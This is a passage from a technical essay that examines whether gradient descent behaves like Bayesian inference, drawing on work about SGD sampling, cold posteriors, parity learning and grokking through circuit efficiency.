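where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the new example with respect to $w_i$, taken at the original weights. Multiplying both sides by the sign $s_i$ turns the update into a subtraction:

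$$\Delta w_i \;\leftarrow\; \Delta w_i - z\,|\Delta w_i|\,g_i.$$

This is a gradient descent step on a single example with a separate learning rate, $z|\Delta w_i|$, for each weight. A final rescaling brings the total size of the changes back to $z$.

For example, if two members have weights of 0.5 each and likelihood factors of 0.9 and 1.1, multiplying gives new weights of 0.45 and 0.55, which already add up to 1. In the network, suppose $z = 0.04$ and both changes are $+0.02$. The factors then correspond to gradients of 2.5 and −2.5, and the learning rate is $0.04 \times 0.02 = 0.0008$. The gradient step moves the changes to 0.018 and 0.022, which are 45% and 55% of 0.04.

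The two procedures diverge slowly if the same factors recur and the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent stays fixed. After two steps, the weights are about 0.401 and 0.599 under Bayes' rule and 0.40 and 0.60 under gradient descent. After ten, they are 0.12 and 0.88 under Bayes' rule and 0 and 1 under gradient descent. Another step of gradient descent would make the first weight negative, which a posterior probability can't be. The Bayesian rule never moves a weight whose change is exactly zero, so the network needs a small initial perturbation before it can learn.

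Benjamin and colleagues note that their rule resembles the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a standard way to combine advice from several experts. It gives each expert a weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for experts with larger losses, then rescales the weights. Bayesian updating has the same form, with the factor being the probability each expert assigned to the observed label. Their rule is also close to approximated exponentiated gradient descent, a 1997 algorithm by Kivinen and Warmuth, applied to the changes in the weights.

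### When the members change during training

A posterior weight summarises a member's past performance, so it is meaningful only if the member stays the same. Members stay nearly the same in the lazy regime, where the gradients of the network's outputs hardly change during training, but in ordinary networks these gradients drift. Benjamin and colleagues found that the gradients of a finite network quickly lost their correlation with their starting values, and that training with the Bayesian rule then broke down. The drift was smaller in wider networks.

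As a repair, they let the reference point move along with the network, so that the members change after every step. With equal tiny perturbations of all the weights, the posterior update becomes

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i - \eta\,(g_i - \bar g),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ is now the current gradient and $\bar g$ is its average over all weights. This is ordinary gradient descent on one example, apart from the subtracted average. But every member now has the same weight, $1/N$ for a network with $N$ weights, before each step. The posterior weights no longer keep any record of past data, and everything the network has learned is in the members themselves. This version recovers gradient descent by giving up the part of the analogy that involves lasting selection.

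The researchers' experiments used a compromise that keeps the accumulated changes $\Delta w_i$ but calculates the likelihood factors from current gradients. Under Bayesian updating with fixed members, learning a new task should not erase an old one, because the order of the data doesn't matter. The researchers tested this on a sequence of five digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Wider networks forgot less under the compromise rule but not under Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, made forgetting worse. When the researchers reset the momentum between tasks, the trend was no longer steady, and a very high setting worked well. Other researchers attribute the benefit of width to less interference between gradients from different tasks, so the Bayesian explanation is not the only one for these results.

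Even with fixed members, posterior weights are best only if the members are independent and well specified. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that members sharing a network and training data are not independent.

### Tiny perturbations are not circuits

The members are also very different from the hypotheses of a Solomonoff inductor. Each one is the original network with a small adjustment, and because $zL < 1$, neither a member nor the mixture can more than double the probability of any label. If an untrained classifier gives each of ten labels a probability of 10%, the mixture can raise the right one to at most 20%, an improvement of one bit. The mixture's top choice might be right every time, but it can't become confident without moving the reference point, which changes its members.

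A circuit normally needs several weights to work together, and the first-order approximation leaves out their joint effect. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in succession, $u$ and $v$, so its final size is proportional to $uv$. If both start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect. Both derivatives are zero, so the two corresponding ensemble members are identical to the original network. Changing both weights to 0.1 would transmit the signal, but the ensemble has no member for that combination.

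Networks that learn new features rely on such joint changes. In networks trained on modular addition, different frequencies compete inside individual neurons, so training changes the candidates while choosing among them. Benjamin and colleagues compare this kind of learning to a particle filter, a method that changes each hypothesis as new data arrive and predicts by a vote of all the hypotheses. They also found that the same gradient step both improves a hypothesis and changes its weight. We therefore can't tell from a large final weight in an ordinary network whether training selected a good circuit that already existed or built one.

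## Whether gradient descent finds what a Bayesian posterior favours

We can also test the Bayesian comparison by ignoring the circuits and looking only at the function that training produces. To do this, we can draw random weights many times, discard every network that gets a training label wrong, and record what the remaining networks predict on new inputs. The share of them that compute a function $f$ is its posterior probability. We can then train the same network many times from random starting weights and record how often training ends at $f$. If gradient descent selects functions as a Bayesian would, the two frequencies should match.

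### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In their main test, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained a million networks, stopped each one after its first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

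For a function that fits the training set $S$, the posterior probability is

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the prior probability of $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The posterior odds between two such functions are therefore the same as their prior odds, so the bias of the untrained network towards simple functions carries over unchanged.

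A random network almost never gets 10,000 labels right, so the researchers couldn't estimate this probability by sampling random networks and discarding those that didn't fit. They instead used the limit of infinite width, where a random network's outputs follow a Gaussian process, a joint normal distribution whose correlations come from the network's kernel. They treated the labels as regression targets of +1 and −1 and conditioned the process on the training set. They then drew a million sets of outputs for the test images, assigning one label to positive outputs and the other to the rest.

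The distributions from SGD and the Gaussian process were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the data has a probability of $10^{-30}$. The functions that appeared in both samples held 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

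The correlations were also strong for other variants of gradient descent, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding a pooling layer to a convolutional network, which engineers do to improve image recognition, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both methods.

Mingard and his co-authors explain the match by the enormous differences in volume. If one function takes up $10^{20}$ times as much parameter space as another, far more starting points will probably lead to it, even though gradient descent doesn't sample at random. By this argument, the match should be weaker when the differences in volume are smaller, and it was weaker after they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions common to both samples held 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD's average error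 was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

The MNIST result is strong evidence that the prior matters, but the agreement on hundreds of functions is less detailed evidence than it looks. Errors on different test images were nearly independent in the experiment, so the probability of a whole set of answers is roughly the product of one probability per image. The two methods will therefore agree on hundreds of functions if they misclassify the same few ambiguous digits at about the same rates.

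The Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so the experiment also compares SGD with a Bayesian learner that can't learn new circuits. Their close agreement may mean that telling odd digits from even ones requires little feature learning. It doesn't show whether SGD matches the posterior on tasks where the hidden layers have to change a lot.

Training settings also affected the error. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on the batch size, so it can't explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, which is fair compared with the 50% error of a typical function that fits the data, but a factor of two is large for an engineer choosing between two networks.

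### Noise and temperature

Theorists already had a reason to expect some resemblance. If one adds the right amount of random noise to every step of gradient descent, the weights wander indefinitely and, in the long run, visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. SGD is noisy anyway, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics if its noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point. The amount of noise would then act as a temperature $T$, and the weights would follow the distribution

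$$p_T(\theta\mid D) \propto \big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to the training labels. At $T=1$, this is the Bayesian posterior.

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the match isn't exact. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it, and how to choose the settings so that the bouncing approximates a posterior. This result describes behaviour near an optimum, not which optimum training will reach. Mingard and colleagues also warn that such long-run arguments may apply only after impossibly long training. They stopped training most of their own networks as soon as the networks fitted the data.

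### Cold posteriors

If the posterior explains why networks generalise, networks drawn from it should predict well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that they often don't. They used a form of Langevin dynamics to sample networks for two tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and telling positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones. At temperature $T=1$, the sampled networks' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. Lowering the temperature helped a lot. On the photographs, the averaged predictions were better than SGD's even at $T=10^{-4}$, and on the reviews the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

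A low temperature sharpens the posterior. At $T=1/10$, the learner counts every training example ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power. In the first section's example with three predictors, the posterior odds between the 0.9 predictor and the 0.5 predictor were 2.9 to 1 after three bits. At $T=1/10$ they would be about 44,000 to 1. If the data come from the model and prior that the learner assumes, overcounting them can't improve its predictions on average. The benefit of a "cold posterior" therefore suggests a fault in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior.

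Wenzel and colleagues tried to find the fault. To check the sampler, they generated artificial data from small random networks, where $T=1$ has to be the best temperature. Both their method and a slower one that corrects its own sampling errors found this temperature. Changing the batch size for the real tasks made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause. An image classifier drawn at random from it typically assigned nearly all photographs to the same few categories. But changing the variance for the weights did not remove the problem, which also grew worse in larger networks.

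### Izmailov's long sampling runs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using a sampler that needs much more computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding across a landscape that is lower where the posterior is higher. They computed every gradient on the full training set and took about 70,000 small steps for each sample. Their CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They kept 720 networks sampled at $T=1$ and averaged their predictions.

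| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Same top answer as the long sampling run on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sampling run, averaged | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one run against two others) |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Average of 50 networks trained by SGD | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |

On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and the lowest log loss of the temperatures they tried. They traced the cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, which is training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they ran Wenzel's code without augmentation. They think a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation, because each photograph then counts as more than one observation.

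The SGD network in this comparison also had to be trained without augmentation. Wenzel's baseline, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, reached 92.2%, higher than any accuracy in the table. The long run therefore shows that the posterior can beat SGD when neither uses augmentation, but engineers normally use it.

These accuracies also don't show whether SGD samples from the posterior. The sampling run averages hundreds of networks, and averaging many SGD networks closes most of the gap. Single networks from the posterior can be very overconfident. On some images, the sampled networks switched between giving the right label a probability near 1 and one near 0, and only their average was sensible.

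On corrupted images, the long sampling run did slightly worse than a single SGD network and much worse than an ensemble of 50. Bushnaq's bound doesn't rule this out, because the networks got no labels for the corrupted images and so couldn't keep updating. Izmailov and colleagues found that a lower temperature made the predictions more robust.

Even these runs may not have reached the whole posterior. Separate runs gave similar predictions, but some individual weights stayed in different ranges, and all the runs could in principle have missed a region that holds most of the probability. Hänni raised a similar worry that practical samplers in general, given a feasible amount of computation, may just move from their starting point to a nearby peak and stay there. Their results would then be better evidence about local search than about Bayesian inference.

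### The dispute since 2021

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attribute the benefit of cold posteriors to assumptions about label noise. The usual priors allow for many mislabelled or ambiguous examples, while the labels in MNIST and CIFAR are mostly clean. A person who trusts those labels would learn little from seeing the same images labelled again, and a colder posterior fits this belief better. They show that for Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under some other prior, but there is no such direct equivalence for classification.

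Data augmentation doesn't seem to fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work that built augmentation into a proper likelihood and still found the effect. The conditions that produce it have been hard to identify, and data-dependent priors seem to weaken it in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) was still investigating whether a better prior could replace the low temperature.

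The dispute still seems open in 2026. Izmailov's runs make it hard to maintain that the posterior always predicts badly at $T=1$. But a similar test on large modern networks would take too much compute, so the claim that their posteriors generalise well rests mostly on theory and small examples. Hänni pointed out in discussion with Bushnaq that the success of SGD is weak evidence for this claim, because SGD may be a quite different learning algorithm from Bayesian inference.

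### Parity

Parity is the clearest case where the two come apart. Suppose there are 20 input bits, and the label says whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset of ten are 1. There are 184,756 possible subsets. Write $s_j = 1$ if bit $j$ belongs to the subset and $s_j = 0$ if it doesn't. Each labelled example then gives a linear equation modulo 2:

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{20}x_{20} = y \pmod 2.$$

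With three bits, for instance, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give $s_1+s_2=1$, $s_2+s_3=1$ and $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives $s_3=1$, so $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$. The label is the parity of the first and third bits.

On a random example, a wrong subset gives the right label half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 30 examples, the chance that any of the 184,755 wrong subsets remains is less than 1 in 5,000. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights and predicts by majority vote makes at most 17 mistakes. The computation is also easy, because a computer can solve 20 equations of this kind almost instantly.

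Gradient descent has to find the subset by small improvements. To see what goes wrong, code each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset $A$ is the product

$$\chi_A(x) = \prod_{j\in A} x_j.$$

Multiplying the parities of two different subsets cancels the bits they share and leaves the parity of the bits that are in only one of them. Over uniformly random inputs, that product averages zero. Every wrong guess is therefore correct on exactly half of all inputs, whether it has nine of the ten bits right or none.

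### Why the gradient contains so little information

The same fact limits what a gradient can reveal. For a network $f_\theta$ with squared error, the gradient with respect to one weight is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\,g(x)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_A(x)\,g(x)], \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i},$$

and only the second term depends on the hidden subset. Since parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages can't add up to more than the mean square of $g$:

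$$\sum_A \mathbb{E}[\chi_A(x)\,g(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2].$$

Because 184,756 subsets share this total, the informative term is typically at most 1/430 of the usual size of $g$. A batch needs roughly 185,000 examples to make its random error that small, whereas solving the equations takes 30.

This reasoning leads to a standard hardness theorem for statistical-query learners, which see the data only through averages. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, there are $N$ possible subsets, and each average may be wrong by up to $\tau$ times the typical size of the quantity being averaged. Then a learner needs about $N\tau^2$ averages, in the worst case, to identify the subset. By the inequality above, at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can shift a given average by more than the allowed error. An answer that ignores the labels is accurate enough for all the others, so each average eliminates at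 most $1/\tau^2$ candidates.

Each gradient step supplies one average per weight. With 100 bits and a hidden subset of 50, $N$ is about $10^{29}$. If $\tau = 0.001$ and the network has a billion weights, training would need at least $10^{14}$ steps. With only 20 bits the theorem rules out very little, so it mainly describes how quickly the problem gets harder as the number of bits grows.

The theorem depends on each bit being +1 with probability 0.5. If the probability is 0.9 instead, a guess with nine of the ten bits right is correct on 82% of inputs, which gives gradient descent a signal to follow. The theorem also assumes the worst possible error in each average, whereas the errors in a real batch depend on its labels and so contain some information. In principle, a specially designed network could use exact gradient steps on single examples to store the data and then solve the equations,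 but ordinary training of ordinary networks is very unlikely to find such a procedure by accident.

A Bayesian learner over networks can also fail to learn parity if its prior gives parity too little weight, but Vaintrob and Hänni's mean-field prior gives it enough. A commenter on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* estimated that a Boolean circuit for the parity of 1,000 bits needs about 2,000 gates at depth ten, and someone replied that Hänni has a depth-two construction.

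### Parity with intermediate targets

Learning a large parity can become easier if the network also has to predict simpler ones. For four bits, the targets could be the parity of the first two, the parity of the last two, and the parity of all four. For 16 bits, a similar tree has 15 targets, each the parity of two inputs or of two earlier targets. Because 20 bits have only 190 pairs, the calculation above allows a typical signal of about 1/14 for a hidden pair, compared with 1/430 for a hidden subset of ten. Once the network has learned the pairs, it can combine them in the same way.

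According to the same reply in *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, no impossibility theorem for SGD applies to this version, and networks learn it in practice. Kernel methods still need exponential time or data, because the kernel formula predicts each target only from that target's own labels, so the additional targets can't help with the full parity.

The reply also reports some early, informal experiments without published data. With 8-bit parity, the first layer already learned part of the final feature. With 16-bit parity, the early layers clearly learned the 4-bit and 8-bit parities first, and the network then combined them. The results seemed to stabilise slowly as the networks became wider.

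### The need for a path

Vaintrob and Hänni conclude from such cases that a chain of local improvements has to lead from a typical random start to the final algorithm. Vaintrob calls this chain a learning story. Hänni's example is the wheel, a simple idea that people can reach by thinking but that has been hard for evolution, also a local search, to produce.

Bushnaq, who had offered his account only as a first approximation, agreed that reachability is a large part of what determines what networks learn. But he didn't accept that local search is as limited as the wheel example suggests. Someone who can't yet design a car might first design one for an imaginary world where wheels turn without an engine, then start from that design when tackling the real problem. Each step is local, but choosing what to work on next can take the search a long way. The parity experiments fit this reply, since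 the intermediate targets let gradient descent reach a function it couldn't otherwise find, although somebody had to know which targets to provide.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference in general. Exact inference with flexible models is NP-hard, so no efficient training method is likely to match the posterior on every problem. The MNIST results are compatible with this. Many features of a handwritten digit each give a little information on their own, so training has many possible paths, and differences in volume can determine much of the outcome.

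Even if training finds the function the posterior favours, the network may not compute it with the algorithm the posterior favours. Vaintrob suggests that a network that had somehow acquired language and logic could learn parity by a roundabout route and end up with an algorithm that gives the right answers but takes up less parameter volume than the most efficient one. Mingard's experiments compare only answers, so they couldn't detect such a difference. Vaintrob expects such differences to be common, because he thinks trained networks often learn solutions that are more modular than the optimal one.

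## Competition between memorising and generalising circuits

Some small networks switch to a different algorithm long after they have learned every training example. Researchers usually study this with modular addition, where the network sees two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 such questions, and the network trains on a fraction of them. It soon gets all the training questions right but nearly all the others wrong. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the other questions jumps to almost 100%. Power and colleagues reported this behaviour in 2021 and named it grokking.

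In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues attribute the jump in test accuracy to competition between two kinds of circuit. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, a generalising circuit does the arithmetic, and the network adds their logits. They tracked the competition by measuring how much of the logits matched the wave patterns that the generalising algorithm produces, and counted the rest as memorisation.

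In one randomly chosen run, the network had memorised the training set by step 200, when its weights were at their largest. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit produced a higher logit for the correct answer than the memorising circuit did. Test loss started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Both circuits were therefore present well before test accuracy improved. The measurement of each circuit's logits is approximate, because it tends to attribute some of the memorised answers to the generalising circuit.

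### Circuit efficiency

The training loss in these experiments has two parts:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first part of the total loss is the average log loss on the training examples, and the second is weight decay with strength $\alpha$. Once a network has every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 always lowers the log loss. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. An efficient circuit produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits give the same training answers, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other, even though its training accuracy is already perfect.

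Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking:

- The network can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that only memorises.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

They checked this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one memorising and one generalising. Gradient descent could change only each table's strength, which was the product of two numbers. The first number started at 0 for both tables. The second started at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other number, so the generalising table's first number initially grew 200 times more slowly. Its second number was also 200 times smaller, so its strength initially grew 40,000 times more slowly. At equal strength,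 the memorising table had twice the weight norm.

The simulation reproduced grokking. The generalising table did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorising table. Test loss never fell when the generalising table was made less efficient, but it fell immediately when both tables started with the same values.

They also worked out how the strengths divide at the lowest loss. Suppose that circuit $i$ has norm $P_i$ at strength 1, and that its norm at strength $w_i$ is $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, where $\kappa$ is the number of layers in a simple ReLU network. If the circuits produce identical training logits and $\kappa$ is below 2, then

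$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent −3, so the generalising table should end up eight times as strong as the memorising one. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. Weight decay can therefore produce either a mixture of circuits or a single circuit, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights.

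### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit already predicts the answer to a new training example, so it doesn't need to change when the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new answer, so it needs more weight norm to keep its logits the same size.

Suppose, for illustration, that producing logits of a given size requires 1 unit of squared norm per 10 examples for memorising, and 50 units for generalising regardless of the number of examples. With 200 examples, memorising requires 20 units, less than generalising. With 2,000 examples, it requires 200, four times as much as generalising. The two are equal at 500 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays at 500.

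To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on datasets large enough that over 95% of the logit norm came from the generalising algorithm. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while generalising networks needed about the same norm at every size. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

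### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on random subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten runs per size.

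On small subsets, accuracy on the remaining questions fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect the researchers named ungrokking. The change from high to low accuracy was sharp, and it came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also found ungrokking in many of nine other tasks. This is strong evidence for the efficiency account. The networks already had the generalising circuit, so they can't have failed to find it, and the second phase of training contained no new examples that might have overwritten it.

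Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the network might end up with a mixture of both and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. Their theory allows it but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy, and many others paused there for millions of steps. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because it had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

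The critical size also depends on where training starts. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but ungrokked networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that started with the generalising circuit always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from random weights had missed a better solution to the training objective. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on a starting point, so this dependence is a milder version of the trouble gradient descent has with parity. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

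Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also observed semi-grokking and found that larger networks need less data to grok. A network with a hidden size of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. When they added a second task that could only be memorised, the network had to be about 1,570 times as large before it generalised on the original arithmetic task.

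### Weight decay as a prior

Weight decay has a standard Bayesian interpretation. With $n$ training examples, multiplying the loss by $-n$ and exponentiating gives

$$e^{-n\mathcal L(\theta)} = p(D\mid\theta)\;e^{-\alpha n\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the network gives to the training labels. The second is proportional to a Gaussian prior in which each weight has mean zero and variance $1/(\alpha n)$. Minimising the loss therefore finds the weights with the highest posterior density, and between two circuits that fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller norm has the higher prior density. The match is imperfect because, if $\alpha$ stays fixed, this prior gets narrower as the dataset grows, whereas a true prior is fixed before the data arrive. Varma and colleagues also used the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead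 of adding a penalty to the loss.

A high density at one point doesn't imply a large volume around it. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and, as in the invented case with 2,000 examples, the two circuits have squared norms of 50 and 200. The prior density at the generalising solution is then $e^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{32}$, times as high. But the generalising circuit would lose this advantage if it needed 11 more weights than the memorising circuit to be fixed to within a thousandth of their range, since each would reduce the log volume by about 6.9 nats.

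A comparison by volume also has a break-even point. A network that can't add has about a 1 in 113 chance of fitting each new training answer, so each example leaves about 1/113 of the volume of such networks, a reduction of 6.8 bits. If generalising networks made up $2^{-6800}$ of the initial volume, another invented number, they would hold most of the posterior after about 1,000 examples. Five examples later, the odds in their favour would be about $2\times10^{10}$ to one. In the ungrokking experiments, however, the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly with dataset size. Weight decay seems to divide strength between circuits inside one network much more gradually than Bayes' rule would divide probability between whole networks.

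### Pope's earlier hypothesis

*Hypothesis*, an Alignment Forum post by Pope (2022), had already proposed that gradient descent favours general circuits, but for a different reason. Pope calls a circuit general if it gives the right answer on many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones. Suppose a network can memorise two answers with two separate attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that look up information elsewhere in the input, or with one head that handles both. Training strengthens each separate head only when its own example comes up, and updates for other examples may damage it between those times. The shared head is strengthened twice as often. Over time, Pope argued, shared circuits replace narrow ones and then merge into still more general ones, until a single circuit computes the whole function.

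Rohin Shah, later one of the lead authors with Varma, objected that this would apply to nearly all machine learning, whereas grokking is rare. He thought gradual merging probably describes most networks and produces their smooth loss curves. In his view, grokking happens only when a task offers no useful steps between memorising the answers and finding the true rule. He also suggested that memorisation is so complicated that training might raise the right answer's probability only to 0.95, while a simpler general circuit could reach 0.99, leaving a small gradient that favours the general circuit. Both points reappear in the 2023 paper, which assumes two separate clusters of circuits with none in between.

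Shah's explanation seemed to predict that raising the learning rate once grokking had started would speed it up, because only the small gradients were slowing it. When Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But it never worked for a task on permutations, and on modular division a fivefold increase destroyed the progress already made. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from fully generalising, but a fiftyfold increase sped up grokking. Shah gave up the prediction, though Pope didn't think faster convergence would have been evidence for either explanation.

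Varma and colleagues' networks grokked even though they were trained on the whole training set at every step, which left no time for a circuit to decay between its examples. Pope's forgetting mechanism therefore isn't necessary for grokking. His other point, that a shared circuit is reinforced by every example it handles, is still relevant. Such a circuit is efficient for much the same reason, because one set of weights handles many examples.

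### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Networks that learn sparse parity, where the label depends on only a few of the input bits, show a similar competition. Varma and colleagues report that Merrill and colleagues found a small subnetwork that produced the correct generalising outputs and grew as the network grokked. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) describe this work as showing a competition between a sparse generalising subnetwork and a dense memorising one. The work extends the two-circuit picture beyond modular arithmetic. But a circuit with fewer active weights doesn't necessarily have a smaller norm, so showing that a circuit is sparse doesn't establish that it is efficient.

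### Does a falling norm cause grokking?

Recent experiments consistently show that weight norm and grokking are related, but their results conflict on what causes what. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 runs, of which 14 had a clear delay before generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. Runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but the norm at memorisation didn't predict the delay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a spread of about 15%.

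Such correlations could arise even if the norm had no effect, so other researchers have controlled the norm directly. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), holding the norm at chosen multiples of its usual value at grokking changed how long grokking took, but the norm did not have to cross a fixed threshold. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), networks generalised quickly and consistently even though the researchers kept rescaling the weights to their original norm. The paper attributes grokking to the size of the training steps relative to the weights. Weight decay would then help by shrinking the weights, so that each step changes the network's features more.

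Matching the norm of a network that generalises early is not enough to make another network generalise. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests an added training objective that encourages the network to represent the true structure of the task. The fastest run generalised 2.75 times as quickly as ordinary training from the same start, although the added objective raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When ordinary training was forced to follow the same norms step by step, none of 15 runs generalised. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also uses a norm-matched control, and identifies a drop in the entropy of the network's internal representations, not a change in norm, as the immediate precursor of generalisation.

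These results are evidence against theories in which total norm alone determines the outcome. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency account, which concerns how much logit each circuit produces from its share of the norm, because total norm can rise while a network shifts weight to a more efficient circuit.

### A race between learning speeds

Efficiency says which circuit should win in the end, but grokking also requires memorisation to come first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately in small Transformers. They timed memorisation on random labels and generalisation on modular division. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill:

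$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ passes through the data}.$$

A network that needs half its capacity to memorise the data takes about 3,100 passes to do so, and one that needs a tenth takes about 37. Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had room to memorise all the answers, because they memorised slowly. As networks got larger, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorisation and generalisation took the same time, though with a systematic offset.

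Song and Ye fitted their formulas to moduli up to 139 and predicted that above about 168 no network of any size would consistently grok. At moduli 197 and 199, every size they tried had at least one run out of ten without a delay. This supports the condition that the generalising circuit must be slower to learn, but it doesn't test efficiency. The measured generalisation time may also include some memorisation, since both can happen in the same run.

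### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, whose networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while the weight norm was increasing, and similar results by Golechha on handwritten digits. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites reports of grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, where competition between two neural circuits can't be the explanation.

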